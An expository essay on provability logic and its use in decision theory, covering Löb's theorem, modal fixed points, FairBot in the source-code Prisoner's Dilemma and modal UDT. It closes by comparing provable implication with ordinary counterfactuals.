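# Provability logic and the conditional "if I do this, that will follow"

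## The question and the logic it needs

Provability logic is a branch of modal logic, the study of operators such as "necessarily" and "possibly". Its operator □ stands for provability in a formal theory of arithmetic, so □X reads "X is provable". Logicians developed it in the early 1970s to find out what theories of arithmetic can prove about their own proofs. Some forty years later, a group of decision theory researchers used it to study agents that are computer programs, have access to source code (their own included), and choose what to do by proving theorems. Such an agent needs conditionals of the form "if I do this, that will follow". Let A be the sentence that the agent takes a certain action and U the sentence that a certain outcome occurs. Provability logic's obvious candidate for the conditional is *provable implication*, □(A → U), which means that the agent's theory proves that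 if A, then U. It is still an open question whether this captures what an agent needs "if I do this" to mean.

### The action not taken

A deterministic program A() outputs either *left* or *right*. Another program, U(), computes the world. It calls A() and then returns a payoff, say 1 for left and 2 for right. A() has the source code of U() and can reconstruct its own by a technique called quining. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses a pair of programs like this and contrasts it with textbook optimisation, where the world is a function f and the agent tries each action a to find the one that makes f(a) largest. U() takes no input and has only one output, and the agent's choice is part of the computation that produces it.

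Suppose that A() in fact outputs left. Then "A() outputs right" is provably false. The output of A() is a mathematical fact, like the thousandth digit of π, and writing down every step of the program's run gives a proof that A() does not output right. By contrast, supposing that the sun suddenly went out contradicts astronomy but no theorem. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives a short version of the puzzle, in which the agent has to work out what would happen if f(x) = c when in fact f(x) = b.

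The ordinary "if … then" of mathematics is no help here. A material implication X → Y is false only when X is true and Y is false, so a false X makes it true whatever Y happens to be. Given that A() outputs left, all of these are true:

- A() = right → U() = 2
- A() = right → U() = 0
- A() = right → U() = 1,000,000

Anybody who reads the code of U() will pick the top line as the real consequence of going right, but nothing in the truth table picks it out. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that such agents need "counterlogicals", conditionals whose "if" clause is logically impossible, and that this rules out most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning. (Philosophers call these conditionals counterpossibles.)

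Conditional probability has the same problem. The probability of U given A is P(U & A)/P(A), which is 0/0 for an action that the agent certainly won't take. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) makes this point about deterministic environments, and adds an example in which the agent is slightly uncertain, so the conditional probability is defined but gives the wrong answer. An agent is almost certain to take a poor action, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent has been damaged and would pay a lot to have itself reset. The best action therefore looks bad because taking it is evidence of the damage.

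Requiring an implication to be provable is at least more selective than requiring it to be true. If a theory does not refute X, it cannot prove both X → Y and X → ¬Y, because those two together refute X. So as long as the theory does not refute the untaken action, provable implication does not link that action to every outcome, which is the main reason to take provability seriously here.

### The game that raised the question

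The turn to provability logic came out of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore gets a player one unit more whatever the other does. Anatol Rapoport nevertheless argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate. J. V. Howard later spelled out the argument: the other player is in my position and reasons as I do, so if I defect we both get 1, and if I cooperate we both get 2. These are two conditionals about the player's own choice, and one of them has a false "if" clause because the player will make only one choice.

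When the players are programs that can read each other's source code, the argument no longer rests on psychology. Howard, R. Preston McAfee and, later, Moshe Tennenholtz described programs that cooperate only with an exact copy of themselves. This is safe, but a stray comment in the code is enough to turn cooperation into defection, as Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because two programs that simulate each other call each other for ever.

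In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) wanted programs that reason about each other instead. They saw counterfactuals such as "what would they do if I did this" as the essence of the problem, so they turned to modal logic, which they describe as a tool for counterfactual reasoning, and in particular to provability logic. They consider it a genuine framework for such reasoning, which is a stronger claim than their theorems require. In provability logic, □ already means that a proof exists, and it takes an argument to show that this meaning also works for "if I did this".

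### Programs and proofs inside arithmetic

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms govern zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and include induction for every formula of the language. The language refers only to numbers, but it can express statements about proofs because Gödel's coding assigns a number to every formula and every finite sequence of formulas. A machine can check whether the number p codes a correct PA proof of the formula with code x, and an arithmetical formula Proof(p, x) expresses that relation. □X abbreviates "some number p codes a proof of X".

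PA can express programs in the same way. For every computable function f, PA has a formula relating inputs to outputs such that, for each input, PA proves that a number satisfies the formula exactly when it is the value of f at that input. So "A() = left" is shorthand for a sentence about numbers. The diagonal lemma is the counterpart of quining. For every formula C(x), there is a sentence S such that PA proves S ↔ C(code of S).

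Provability logic proper, known as GL after Gödel and Löb, keeps only the propositional skeleton of all this. Its formulas contain variables, the usual connectives, the contradiction ⊥ and □. Its axioms are the propositional tautologies and all instances of two schemes:

- □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y)
- □(□X → X) → □X

GL has two rules. Modus ponens infers Y from X and X → Y. Necessitation infers □X from X, but only when X is a theorem. X → □X is not a theorem in general, since a truth can lack a proof. GL also proves □X → □□X, meaning that whatever is provable is provably provable. It does not prove □X → X in general, because of Löb's theorem, discussed below.

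GL is a small logic, but it captures everything about PA that its language can express. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence that results from filling in the variables, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts. *A primer on provability logic*, a post for people who work on agents of this kind, concludes that nobody needs to memorise the axioms, because one can settle a question about GL by reasoning about PA. A computer can also decide whether any given formula is a theorem of GL, which is not possible for PA, and two of the 2014 paper's co-authors wrote a program that checks its results.

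### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about sentences equivalent to their own provability. If PA proves X ↔ □X, does anything follow about X? M. H. Löb gave the answer three years later, and it covers far more than Henkin's case:

**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X.

Surprisingly, PA proves □X → X only when it also proves X. Barasz and colleagues assume, as most mathematicians would, that PA is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. Soundness makes □X → X true for every X, including those PA can't prove. Critch's example is the Riemann Hypothesis. Even without knowing whether the hypothesis is true, it seems safe to claim that if PA proves it, then it is true. But if PA proved that claim, PA would also prove the hypothesis, and would therefore be unsound if the hypothesis is false.

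The proof is short. Assume that PA proves □X → X. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence S for which PA proves S ↔ (□S → X). Then PA proves each of the following:

1. □S → □(□S → X), from the left-to-right half of the equivalence, by necessitation and the distribution of □ over →.
2. □S → (□□S → □X), by distributing □ again.
3. □S → □□S, since provable sentences are provably provable.
4. □S → □X, from steps 2 and 3.
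5. □S → X, from step 4 and the assumption.
6. S, because step 5 is the right-hand side of the equivalence.
7. □S, from step 6 by necessitation.
8. X, from steps 5 and 7.

The second axiom scheme of GL, which first appeared in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, is this theorem in modal form. *Open technical problem*, a post that asks for a more intuitive proof, informally compares X to a prophecy: if it's believed that believing the prophecy would make it come true, then the prophecy will be believed. The comparison helps as long as one remembers that □X → X has to be a theorem, not merely true.

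Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when X is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses that PA is consistent. If PA proved this sentence, it would also prove ⊥, by Löb's theorem. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

### Stronger theories, and models as worlds

An obvious response is to add the missing statement as an axiom. PA+1 is PA together with ¬□⊥. PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency either, so PA+2 adds that statement, and so on. In general, PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) is PA+n plus the statement that PA+n is consistent. Each consistency statement has one more box than the one before. For example, PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA proves □⊥, so ¬□□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA+1. If PA is sound, every added axiom is true and every PA+n is sound.

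Even the simplest programs show the gap between PA and PA+1. DefectBot defects against everybody, and PA proves this. But PA does not prove that there is no PA proof of "DefectBot cooperates". Such a proof would make PA inconsistent, so ruling it out requires ¬□⊥, which is provable in PA+1 but not in PA.

Models make these facts easier to picture. A model of PA is a structure in which the axioms hold, and by Gödel's completeness theorem PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model. The natural numbers are the standard model. Other models also contain non-standard elements, which are not any of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Since PA does not prove ¬□⊥, □⊥ is true in some models. In those models an element satisfies the formula "p codes a proof of ⊥", but the element is non-standard and codes no actual proof. Because ⊥ is still false there, □X → X fails when X is ⊥.

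Modal logicians usually explain □ through possible worlds: □X holds at a world when X holds at every world accessible from it. For GL, accessibility must be transitive, and there can be no endless chain w₁, w₂, w₃, … in which each world has access to the next. Every path therefore ends at a world with nothing accessible from it, and □⊥ holds there because there is no accessible world where ⊥ fails. Henk's *Kripke Models Built from Models of Arithmetic* shows that the worlds can be models of PA themselves. It defines relations between models under which □X is true in a model exactly when X is true in all the models accessible from it. □(A → U) then means that U holds in every accessible model in which the agent takes action A. This begins to look like a counterfactual, though the models concerned may contain phantom proofs.

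### Sentences that refer to their own provability

Agents that read each other's code are defined circularly, because what each does depends on what the other does. A circular definition may have no solution, as with p ↔ ¬p, or more than one, as with p ↔ p, which holds whether p is true or false. Barasz and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier scheme by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in which programs condition directly on each other's outputs.

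Boxes remove the trouble. Suppose that p occurs in a formula F(p) only inside □. The fixed point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, guarantees a formula B without p for which GL proves B ↔ F(B), and any two such formulas are provably equivalent. Known algorithms compute B. Some cases:

| Equation | Solution |
|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □p | ⊤ (any tautology) |
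| p ↔ □(p → q) | □q |

The top row is Gödel's unprovable sentence, which is equivalent to the consistency of PA. The middle row is Henkin's sentence, which is provable by Löb's theorem. The bottom row has the shape of an agent that acts exactly when PA proves "if I act, then q". Substituting □q for p to check the solution gives □q ↔ □(□q → q). One direction is Löb's axiom, and the other is trivial because a proof of q also proves that anything implies q. So this agent acts exactly when PA proves q, without the condition "if I act". In a realistic problem q itself depends on p, which requires the version of the theorem for several interlocking equations, also stated in *A primer on provability logic*.

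### FairBot

The best-known use of this machinery is FairBot, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma with exchange of source code. FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects:

FairBot(X) = C ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C]

If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only when it finds a proof in PA that the opponent will cooperate with it, and what PA proves is true.

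Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other. Defection seems more likely, because each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and both searches seem bound to fail. Critch reports that every one of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face this question got it wrong at first, himself included. Write P for "the first program cooperates with the second" and Q for "the second cooperates with the first". PA proves □P → Q and □Q → P directly from the code. A proof of P ∧ Q contains a proof of each half, so PA also proves □(P ∧ Q) → (P ∧ Q). By Löb's theorem, PA proves P ∧ Q. Vladimir Slepnev found this result in an unpublished draft.

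The argument also works when the two programs differ. They can be written in different programming languages or even, within limits, search for proofs in different formal systems. But the outcome depends on which action the proof triggers. If a program instead defects exactly when it proves that its opponent defects, the same reasoning shows that two copies of it will defect.

This version of FairBot is an idealisation. To defect, it must establish that no proof exists, which requires a *provability oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether a given sentence has a proof. Critch removed the need for the oracle by having FairBot search only proofs shorter than k characters. Two copies of this FairBot defect if k is too small for them to prove anything, and cooperate once k is large enough.

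The oracle also changes whether PA can refute the action not taken, as it could for the halting program A(). Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates exactly if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, which is equivalent to □⊥. So FairBot defects, but PA can neither prove nor disprove that it does, and in some non-standard models of PA, FairBot cooperates.

FairBot's one obvious weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot *and* PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot. The second proof uses PA+1 because with PA in both places, PrudentBot would no longer cooperate with its own copy. The second test comes close to the question "what would they do if I defected?", but it replaces the supposition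 with a fact about DefectBot, a different program that really does defect. An opponent that reads source code can treat DefectBot and a defecting PrudentBot differently.

Neither program, then, evaluates an implication whose "if" clause is about its own output. FairBot only has to establish what its opponent does. An agent that compares its actions by their results needs such implications for all the actions it could take, even though it will take only one of them. One such agent is modal UDT, a version of updateless decision theory in GL that takes the first action it finds that provably implies the best outcome.

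## Provable implication as the agent's conditional

An agent that decides by proving theorems in PA can count "if I take A, then U" as true exactly when □(A → U) is true. Here A and U are complete sentences of arithmetic, such as "A() = right" and "U() = 2". Neither contains a variable for the choice, so the agent can't substitute one action after another. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, notes that a control problem usually states explicitly how the outcome depends on some control variables, and that it looks meaningless otherwise. With provable implication, the agent works out this dependence by proving from the source code what each of its possible outputs implies.

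The agent doesn't need to know where it appears in the world program. Suppose that U() calls some other program instead of A(), and that PA proves this program and A() always return the same value. Then if PA proves that the other program returning a certain value implies some result, it also proves that A() returning that value implies the same result.

### Slepnev's proof-searching programs

Slepnev's first version, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), is a program that one could write in Python. His example is Newcomb's problem. A perfect predictor puts $1,000,000 in a box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box ("one-boxing"), and otherwise leaves it empty. Another box always holds $1,000, and the agent may take both ("two-boxing"). Slepnev models this with a world program that calls the agent's program twice, once to fill the boxes and once to pay out.

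The agent searches for proofs, up to a maximum length, of sentences of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u". When the search ends, it takes the largest u it has found and returns the corresponding a. It can easily prove from the code of the world program alone that one-boxing implies 1,000,000 and two-boxing implies 1,000, so it one-boxes.

Slepnev calls the reason this works "very weird". The agent returns only one value, so its implications about all the other values have false "if" clauses. But the agent acts on the implication with the largest payoff, which makes that implication's "if" clause true. If PA is sound, the implication is also true, so the payoff follows.

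That leaves the worry that the agent might prove something absurd about an action it won't take. Suppose PA proved both that two-boxing implies 1,000 and that two-boxing implies 0. Together these refute two-boxing, so PA can also prove that two-boxing implies ten million, or any other sum. If the extra steps of that derivation fit under the length limit, the agent would find the larger sum and two-box, which PA has proved it doesn't do. So in that case, if PA is sound, it can't prove both of the original implications.

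The argument supports only the implication that the agent acts on. A commenter on the post considered an agent that proves "1 implies 5" and "2 implies 1,000", and so returns 2. It gets 1,000, but nothing shows that it would have got 5 by returning 1. The commenter saw no clear meaning in that claim beyond the search finding the theorem. Slepnev claimed to have explained only counterfactuals about oneself. He says an agent that reasons the same way about what another agent could do will fail badly.

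He was also unhappy with the length limit, a "magic constant" that one can't derive from the world program. Dropping the limit doesn't help, since the agent may stop at a misleading proof before it reaches the one that matters. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), which develops an idea of Nesov's and his own, uses an oracle to determine whether a proof exists. The new agent first applies the chicken rule, which guards against spurious proofs. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent takes that action at once. Otherwise, for each action, it looks for a payoff that the action provably implies. If some action has none, the agent gives up, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest payoff.

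Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent picks in advance the best rule for turning inputs into outputs. For a program without inputs, that means picking one output. Benson-Tilsen (2014) credits Slepnev with a precise model of UDT for an agent in a known, deterministic universe.

### The simplest agent in four worlds

Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014) does without programs. The agent is now a sentence A, which is true if the agent acts and false if it doesn't, and the outcome is a sentence U. The simplest agent acts exactly when acting provably implies the outcome:

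A ↔ □(A → U)

Whether A is true depends on U. In the four simplest worlds, U is always true, always false, equivalent to A, or equivalent to ¬A. The last column of the table assumes that PA is consistent.

| World | Equation for A | Solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = ⊤ | A ↔ □(A → ⊤) | ⊤ | The agent acts; U is true |
| U = ⊥ | A ↔ □(A → ⊥) | □⊥ | The agent does not act; U is false |
| U = A | A ↔ □(A → A) | ⊤ | The agent acts; U is true |
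| U = ¬A | A ↔ □(A → ¬A) | □⊥ | The agent does not act; U is true |

When U is ⊤ or A, the box contains a tautology. PA proves every tautology, so the right-hand side is true and the agent acts.

The equation p ↔ □(p → q) has the solution □q, so when U is ⊥, the equation A ↔ □(A → ⊥) has the solution □⊥. Since A → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬A, we can also write this equation as A ↔ □¬A.

When U is ¬A, the formula inside the box is A → ¬A. A sentence that implies its own negation is false, so this formula is equivalent to ¬A, as A → ⊥ is. The equation and its solution are therefore the same as for U = ⊥.

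U is true in every world except U = ⊥, where no action could make it true. Slepnev describes the agent as trying to make U true and succeeding. Only U = A and U = ¬A test this, since the action makes no difference in the other two worlds. In *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev presents these two worlds as offers of chocolate. When "yes" gets the chocolate, the agent proves that "yes" leads to chocolate and answers "yes". When "no" gets it, the agent finds no proof that "yes" leads to chocolate and answers "no".

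The agent gets its chocolate in a different way in each case. When "no" is the right answer, the agent gives it because its only test fails, without having established anything about "no". Its theory doesn't prove that it will get the chocolate either, because U is then ¬□⊥, which PA can't prove. To compare its options, an agent has to test implications from each of them.

Slepnev calls the relation between A and U "logical causality". One commenter thought the name too broad because it suggests that the method can handle any mathematical supposition, such as "what if π = 3?", when it covers only suppositions about the agent's own actions.

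### Decision theories and decision problems

Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote the 2014 paper on the Prisoner's Dilemma, gave the general definitions in a comment on Slepnev's post. Let the variables a₁, …, aₘ stand for the available actions and u₁, …, uₙ for the possible outcomes.

- A *modal decision theory* consists of formulas F₁, …, Fₘ, where Fᵢ is the condition under which the agent takes action i. The formulas may mention actions and outcomes, but only inside □.
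- A *modal decision problem* consists of formulas G₁, …, Gₙ, where Gⱼ is the condition under which outcome j occurs. These may mention actions anywhere, inside □ or outside it.

It must also be provable that the agent takes exactly one action and that exactly one outcome occurs. The simplest agent fits the scheme if not acting counts as an action. Its condition for acting is □(a → u), and the condition for the outcome is ⊤, ⊥, a or ¬a.

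The two definitions differ because a world program can call A() and use the answer, but the agent cannot call the world program, since each would then call the other forever. The agent therefore has to reason about the world through proofs, which GL represents by putting statements about the world inside □. Without this restriction, an agent could be defined to act exactly when the outcome does not occur. In a world where the outcome occurs exactly when the agent acts, that definition would require a ↔ ¬a.

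With the restriction, every modal decision theory has a definite result in every modal decision problem that offers the same numbers of actions and outcomes. We find it by replacing each uⱼ in the agent's formulas with Gⱼ. Since every uⱼ was inside a box, this gives a system of equations in which the actions occur only inside □. The fixed point theorem gives sentences A₁, …, Aₘ that solve the system. One can solve for a₁ while treating the other actions as fixed, substitute the solution into the equation for a₂, and so on; *A primer on provability logic* includes a proof along these lines. Substituting the solutions into the Gⱼ gives the outcome.

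Löb's theorem implies that the solution is unique. Suppose A and B both satisfy a single equation p ↔ F(p), where p appears in F only inside □.

1. □(A ↔ B) → (F(A) ↔ F(B)) is provable, because F(A) and F(B) differ only inside boxes, and there provably equivalent sentences can replace each other.
2. A is equivalent to F(A), and B to F(B), so □(A ↔ B) → (A ↔ B) is provable.
3. By Löb's theorem, A ↔ B is provable.

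The same argument works for several equations when applied to the conjunction of all the equivalences. Step 1 fails if p occurs outside a box, as in p ↔ p, which every sentence satisfies.

The solution is unique even among sentences that GL can't express. If PA proves that some sentences of arithmetic satisfy the equations, then PA also proves them equivalent to the modal solution. A short formula can therefore stand in for a program. PA can show from an agent's source code that "A() = right" satisfies a certain modal equation. PA then proves "A() = right" equivalent to the equation's solution, whatever language the programmer used.

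### The modal UDT algorithm

Modal UDT is the decision theory that results from this procedure:

1. Go through the outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, go through the actions in a fixed order. If PA proves that taking the action implies the outcome, take the action and stop.
3. If no action provably implies any outcome, take a default action.

Slepnev's version first collects all the provable action-outcome pairs, then picks the action from the best pair, which gives the same choice. In a formula, "if PA proves" becomes □ and "otherwise" becomes ¬□, so actions and outcomes appear only inside □ in the condition for taking each action. The procedure is therefore a modal decision theory, and the fixed point theorem applies to it.

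The pair of programs that introduced the subject is a problem with two actions and two outcomes. L means "the agent goes left" and R means "the agent goes right". Exactly one of them is true, and U() returns a payoff of 1 exactly if L and 2 exactly if R. We assume that the agent considers left before right.

The agent begins with the payoff of 2 and tests whether PA proves that going left implies it. That implication is L → R, which is equivalent to ¬L, so the agent goes left if PA proves that it doesn't. If this test fails, the agent tests whether PA proves that going right implies a payoff of 2. That implication is R → R, which PA proves, so the agent goes right and never considers the payoff of 1. The condition for going left is therefore L ↔ □¬L. This is the equation from the world U = ⊥, and its solution is □⊥. If PA is consistent, the agent goes right and gets 2.

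If the agent considers right before left, the test that succeeds comes first, so R is ⊤ and PA proves that the agent goes right. PA also refutes L, so it proves that going left implies a payoff of 2, or any other payoff. These spurious proofs don't affect the agent's choice, because it has already stopped at the best outcome.

Whichever order the agent uses, it takes the action in the first implication it finds provable. If PA is sound, that implication is true, so the outcome follows since the agent takes the action. This makes longer problems easy to work out, because the procedure can't stop at an implication whose action would not bring about its outcome.

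In Newcomb's problem, let A be "the agent one-boxes". The agent gets the million exactly if A and the thousand exactly if ¬A. From best to worst, Slepnev ranks the outcomes as both sums, the million alone and the thousand alone, and the agent considers one-boxing first. The first three tests settle the matter:

- "One-boxing gets both sums" is A → (A ∧ ¬A), which is equivalent to ¬A. If PA proves it, the agent one-boxes.
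- "Two-boxing gets both sums" is ¬A → (A ∧ ¬A), which is equivalent to A. If PA proves this but not ¬A, the agent two-boxes.
- "One-boxing gets the million alone" is A → A. PA proves it, so if the procedure gets this far, the agent one-boxes.

Here A means that the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, and □ means "PA proves that". The agent's decision procedure gives A ↔ (□¬A ∨ ¬□A). Two of its tests check whether PA proves that one-boxing, or two-boxing, yields both sums. If PA is sound, both tests fail, because if either succeeded, the agent would do the opposite of what PA had proved. PA therefore doesn't prove A, so by the equivalence the agent one-boxes.

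The exact solution is A ↔ (□⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥), and one can find it mechanically using the worlds of GL. The rank of a world is the length of the longest path out of it. At rank 0 no world is accessible, so every □ sentence is true, including □¬A, and A is true. At rank 1 the only accessible worlds have rank 0, where A is true, so □A is true, □¬A is false, and A is false. From rank 2 upwards A is true in some accessible worlds and false in others, so □A and □¬A are both false and A is true. Any formula without variables has the same truth value at every rank from some point on. If PA is sound, that is its truth value for the natural numbers.

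The solution also shows how strong a theory must be to predict the agent. The formula ¬□□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA+1, so PA+2 proves that the agent one-boxes and PA+1 does not. In the problem with left and right, PA+1 is enough to predict the agent when it considers left first.

The same procedure handles strategies that use chance. Slepnev adapts Piccione and Rubinstein's puzzle about an absent-minded driver, who comes to two identical intersections on the way home and can't tell which one he is at. To get home, he must continue at the first and exit at the second. He sees a coin flip at each. The sentence A₁ states that he continues on heads, and A₂ states that he continues on tails. If both flips land the same way, he does the same thing twice and doesn't get home. If they land heads then tails, he gets home exactly if A₁ ∧ ¬A₂, and if tails then heads, exactly if ¬A₁ ∧ A₂. The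 agent looks for a strategy that provably gets him home in all four cases, then in exactly three, and so on. No strategy works in more than one case, so if PA is sound, no test succeeds until the agent reaches one case in four. It then settles on continuing on heads and exiting on tails.

### What the oracle idealises

Like the original FairBot, modal UDT needs a provability oracle, because it moves on from an implication only if that implication has no proof. A search through all possible proofs can't establish this, since it never ends when there is no proof. A halting oracle, which determines whether a given program ever stops, also works, because the agent can use it to check whether a search for the proof would stop.

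Slepnev idealises the agent deliberately, to find out which decision is correct regardless of how much computation the reasoning takes, not to model human decisions or design efficient algorithms. For decision problems written as modal formulas, an ordinary program can compute what the idealised agent does, because GL is decidable. A program from 2015 does this for modal UDT. Deciding GL is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the input. *A primer on provability logic* suggests that this may not matter much in practice, since most of the formulas of interest are so short.

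PA generally can't prove that an agent makes a choice that depends on there being no proof, such as FairBot's defection against DefectBot. For the same reason, PA can't refute L when the agent considers left before right. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes this as the main benefit of the oracle, which puts determinism "just out of the formal system's reach". The protection is only partial in modal UDT, because PA can confirm that a proof exists and can therefore prove what an agent does when its first test succeeds.

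### Proofs of bounded length

Without an oracle, the agent can consider only proofs of up to k symbols, as Slepnev's 2010 program did. Every test then ends, and a failed test means only that no proof that short exists. Slepnev describes programs of this kind as "almost" equivalent to the version in PA.

One difference is that GL no longer applies as it stands. Under its first axiom scheme, Y is provable if X → Y and X are both provable. But if the proofs of X → Y and X each have almost k symbols, the proof that combines them has more than k, and the agent won't find it. Results that rely on Löb's theorem then need a version that tracks proof length, like the one Critch used for bounded FairBots. Fallenstein had worked out definitions of decision theory and decision problem for bounded agents before offering the modal definitions as a simpler stepping stone.

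One advantage of bounded search is that it doesn't need a finite list of outcomes, whereas modal UDT does because each outcome has its own formula. A commenter on *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* suggested that a bounded agent could look for proofs that an action yields *at least* a certain expected payoff and take the action with the highest guarantee it finds.

A bounded agent is a program that halts, so PA can prove what it does. The obvious proof goes through the agent's run step by step. Since the run includes a search through all proofs of up to k symbols, that proof is far longer than k symbols, and the agent never finds it. But there may be a shorter proof of the same fact, and an agent that finds one can be misled by spurious proofs.

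Computing time is a further obstacle, because the number of strings to check grows exponentially with k. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* doubted that the search would finish even for Newcomb's problem, and Slepnev agreed that the program was completely impractical. He suggested that a more realistic agent might be a "listener", which would only check proofs it got from elsewhere, such as books on game theory.

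## How provable implication differs from an ordinary counterfactual

Modal UDT chooses well in all the problems above, but that doesn't settle whether □(A → U) means what people mean by "if I did A, U would follow". Provable implication breaks some of the rules that ordinary counterfactuals obey. Some of the differences come from putting an arrow inside a box, whatever the box means, and others come from reading the box as provability.

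### Strict implication, nearest worlds and interventions

In the 1910s C. I. Lewis, who was dissatisfied with material implication, proposed *strict implication*, written □(x → y) in modern notation, which holds only when x → y is necessary. *Lewis meets Brouwer* (Litak and Visser, 2017) traces modern modal logic back to this proposal. Lewis wanted a conditional that holds exactly when one can validly deduce y from x. If □ stands for provability in PA, □(x → y) is that conditional, because PA proves x → y exactly when y follows from x together with PA's axioms.

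A strict conditional is true if y holds in every accessible world where x holds. Some philosophers analyse English counterfactuals this way. In the more popular analysis, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis (a different Lewis) developed around 1970, y need only hold in the *closest* worlds where x holds. David Lewis measured closeness by similarity to the actual world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains, to judge what would have happened if a glass had dropped, we consider worlds that are like ours except that the glass drops, and ignore worlds where bubble wrap suddenly appears around it.

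Judea Pearl's account uses equations instead of worlds. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (Halpern 2011) gives the example of a forest fire that starts if lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match. Each variable is 0 or 1, and the equation for the fire is Fire = max(Lightning, Match). Lightning and Match have their own equations, which depend on factors outside the model. To find out what would happen without lightning, one replaces the equation for Lightning with Lightning = 0 and solves the equations again. This replacement is called an *intervention*. In the new solution, there is a fire exactly if the arsonist drops a match.

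### Strengthening and contraposition

If PA proves x → y, it also proves (x ∧ z) → y for any z. Ordinary counterfactuals don't seem to allow this *strengthening* of the "if" clause. "If I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won the race" may be true, while "if I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, I would have won the race" is false. In the closest worlds where the speaker is an Olympic athlete, neither leg is broken, so the second conditional depends on more distant worlds.

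Interventions don't allow strengthening either. Suppose that lightning strikes. Without a match there would still be a fire, but without a match and without lightning there would be none. Now suppose that a theory proves both the equation for the fire and that lightning strikes. It then proves that "no match" implies a fire. It also proves that "no match and no lightning" implies a fire, because it refutes that "if" clause by proving that lightning strikes.

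Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1947 that it is hard to say which facts carry over into a counterfactual supposition without relying on other counterfactuals. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that the match was dry and that there was oxygen, but not that the match stayed unlit. Provable implication simply carries over every theorem of PA. For the agent that chooses between left and right, these theorems include everything PA can prove from the code of U(), so the implication from going right to a payoff of 2 doesn't depend on a further condition like the presence of oxygen. Unfortunately, they also include any theorem about which way the agent goes.

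*Contraposition* turns "if x, then y" into "if not y, then not x". The two are equivalent as material implications, so PA proves both or neither. An ordinary counterfactual can be true while its contrapositive is false, as an example from David Lewis shows. Olga went to a party hoping to see Boris, who wanted to go but stayed at home to avoid her. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. But it is false that if Olga had not gone, Boris would not have gone, since he would have had no reason to stay at home.

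Interventions also run from cause to effect. Making lightning strike produces a fire, but preventing the fire doesn't affect the lightning, because the lightning's equation is unchanged. By contrast, if PA proves that going right implies a payoff of 2, it also proves the contrapositive, that any other payoff implies not going right. Read as a counterfactual, the contrapositive makes the agent's choice a consequence of its payoff. An agent can also be misled by implications that run backwards from an action to the reasoning behind it.

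Provable implication is also *transitive*, meaning that if PA proves x → y and y → z, it proves x → z. Stalnaker showed that ordinary counterfactuals are not transitive, using the example of J. Edgar Hoover, the fiercely patriotic head of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist. If he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. But if he had been born a Russian, he would not have been a traitor. A proof-searching agent needs transitivity because it combines facts about several programs into one implication.

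Disjunctions behave differently as well. PA proves (x ∨ z) → y exactly when it proves both x → y and z → y. English counterfactuals don't seem to work this way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Spain wants to stay neutral but would rather side with the Axis than with the Allies. If it had joined either side, it would have joined the Axis, but it doesn't follow that if it had joined the Allies, it would have joined the Axis. Halpern notes that causal models give no obvious meaning to a counterfactual with "or" in its "if" clause.

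Strengthening, contraposition and transitivity do not depend on Löb's theorem. *Conditionals* points out that they hold for □(x → y) even in K, the minimal modal logic. Haze, in *Sufficient Conditions for Counterfactual Transitivity and Antecedent Strengthening*, argues that ordinary counterfactuals also permit strengthening and transitivity if every world relevant to the conclusion is relevant to each premise. Provable implication always meets this condition because all its conditionals are about the same accessible worlds.

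Some philosophers dispute that English counterfactuals break these rules. They point out that the sentences about the athlete sound much worse in reverse order. It is odd to say "with a broken leg I would have lost" and then "if I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won". Defenders of the strict analysis say that a counterfactual presupposes that its "if" clause holds in some accessible world, and that listeners add worlds when it doesn't, so mentioning the broken leg adds new worlds. For an agent, adding worlds would mean using a weaker theory, which has more models. But this doesn't help a program that halts, because any theory that can prove each step of the program's run also proves that the program doesn't take the other action.

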